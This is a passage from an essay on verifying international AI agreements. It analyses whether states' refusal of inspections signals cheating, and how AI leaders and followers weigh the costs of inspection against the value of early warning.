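Baker and colleagues mention that observers could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define it as a violation in itself. The first option requires the condition in the title of the online essay *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*. If c is near zero, refusal is good evidence of a violation. But if a compliant state faces losses like those in the table at the start of this section, a rule that treats refusal as a sign of guilt will repeat Washington's mistake about Iraq. Defining refusal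 as a violation in itself is safer, because the state then faces a penalty that both sides agreed on, and nobody has to claim that it is hiding a training run.

### Whether the leader has more to lose

A state that leads in AI has better training methods and weights for others to steal, so its c is probably higher. It also has less to fear from a surprise, so it gains less from the warning it would get in return. Daley adds that if a large enough lead in AI gave lasting dominance, the leader would not want to give any warning, while the state behind would welcome one.

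Suppose c is 6 for the leader and 2 for the follower, and early warning of the other's runs is worth 3 to the leader and 5 to the follower. The leader would refuse to open up even if it had kept every promise, because it would lose more than it gained. A compliant follower would open up, but if p is 10 percent and L is 10, so would a follower that cheats, because it would lose only 3 on average and gain 5. An observer who took openness as proof of compliance and refusal as proof of cheating could therefore clear a violator and accuse a compliant state.

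Other losses fall more heavily on the follower. A list of its chips would show how few it has, and a rival could use that to put more pressure on it. If its software is slower, it is more likely to face false alarms over unexplained chip time. The follower's c may therefore be higher than one would expect from the quality of its models.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability and the competition as an industrial one over chips, factories, talent and energy, which nobody can count and cap like missiles. It thinks China gains if others slow down while China tries to speed up. An observer with this view would learn nothing about China's intentions from an open data center, because the competition would continue everywhere else.

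Neither government can be sure which of them is ahead, since each keeps its best models and methods secret. That uncertainty may help, because a government that thinks it might be behind has more reason to want a warning. If both think so, both may accept checks that a government confident of its lead would refuse. But inspections could remove the uncertainty by showing each side where it stands, and whichever was ahead might then want to leave the agreement.
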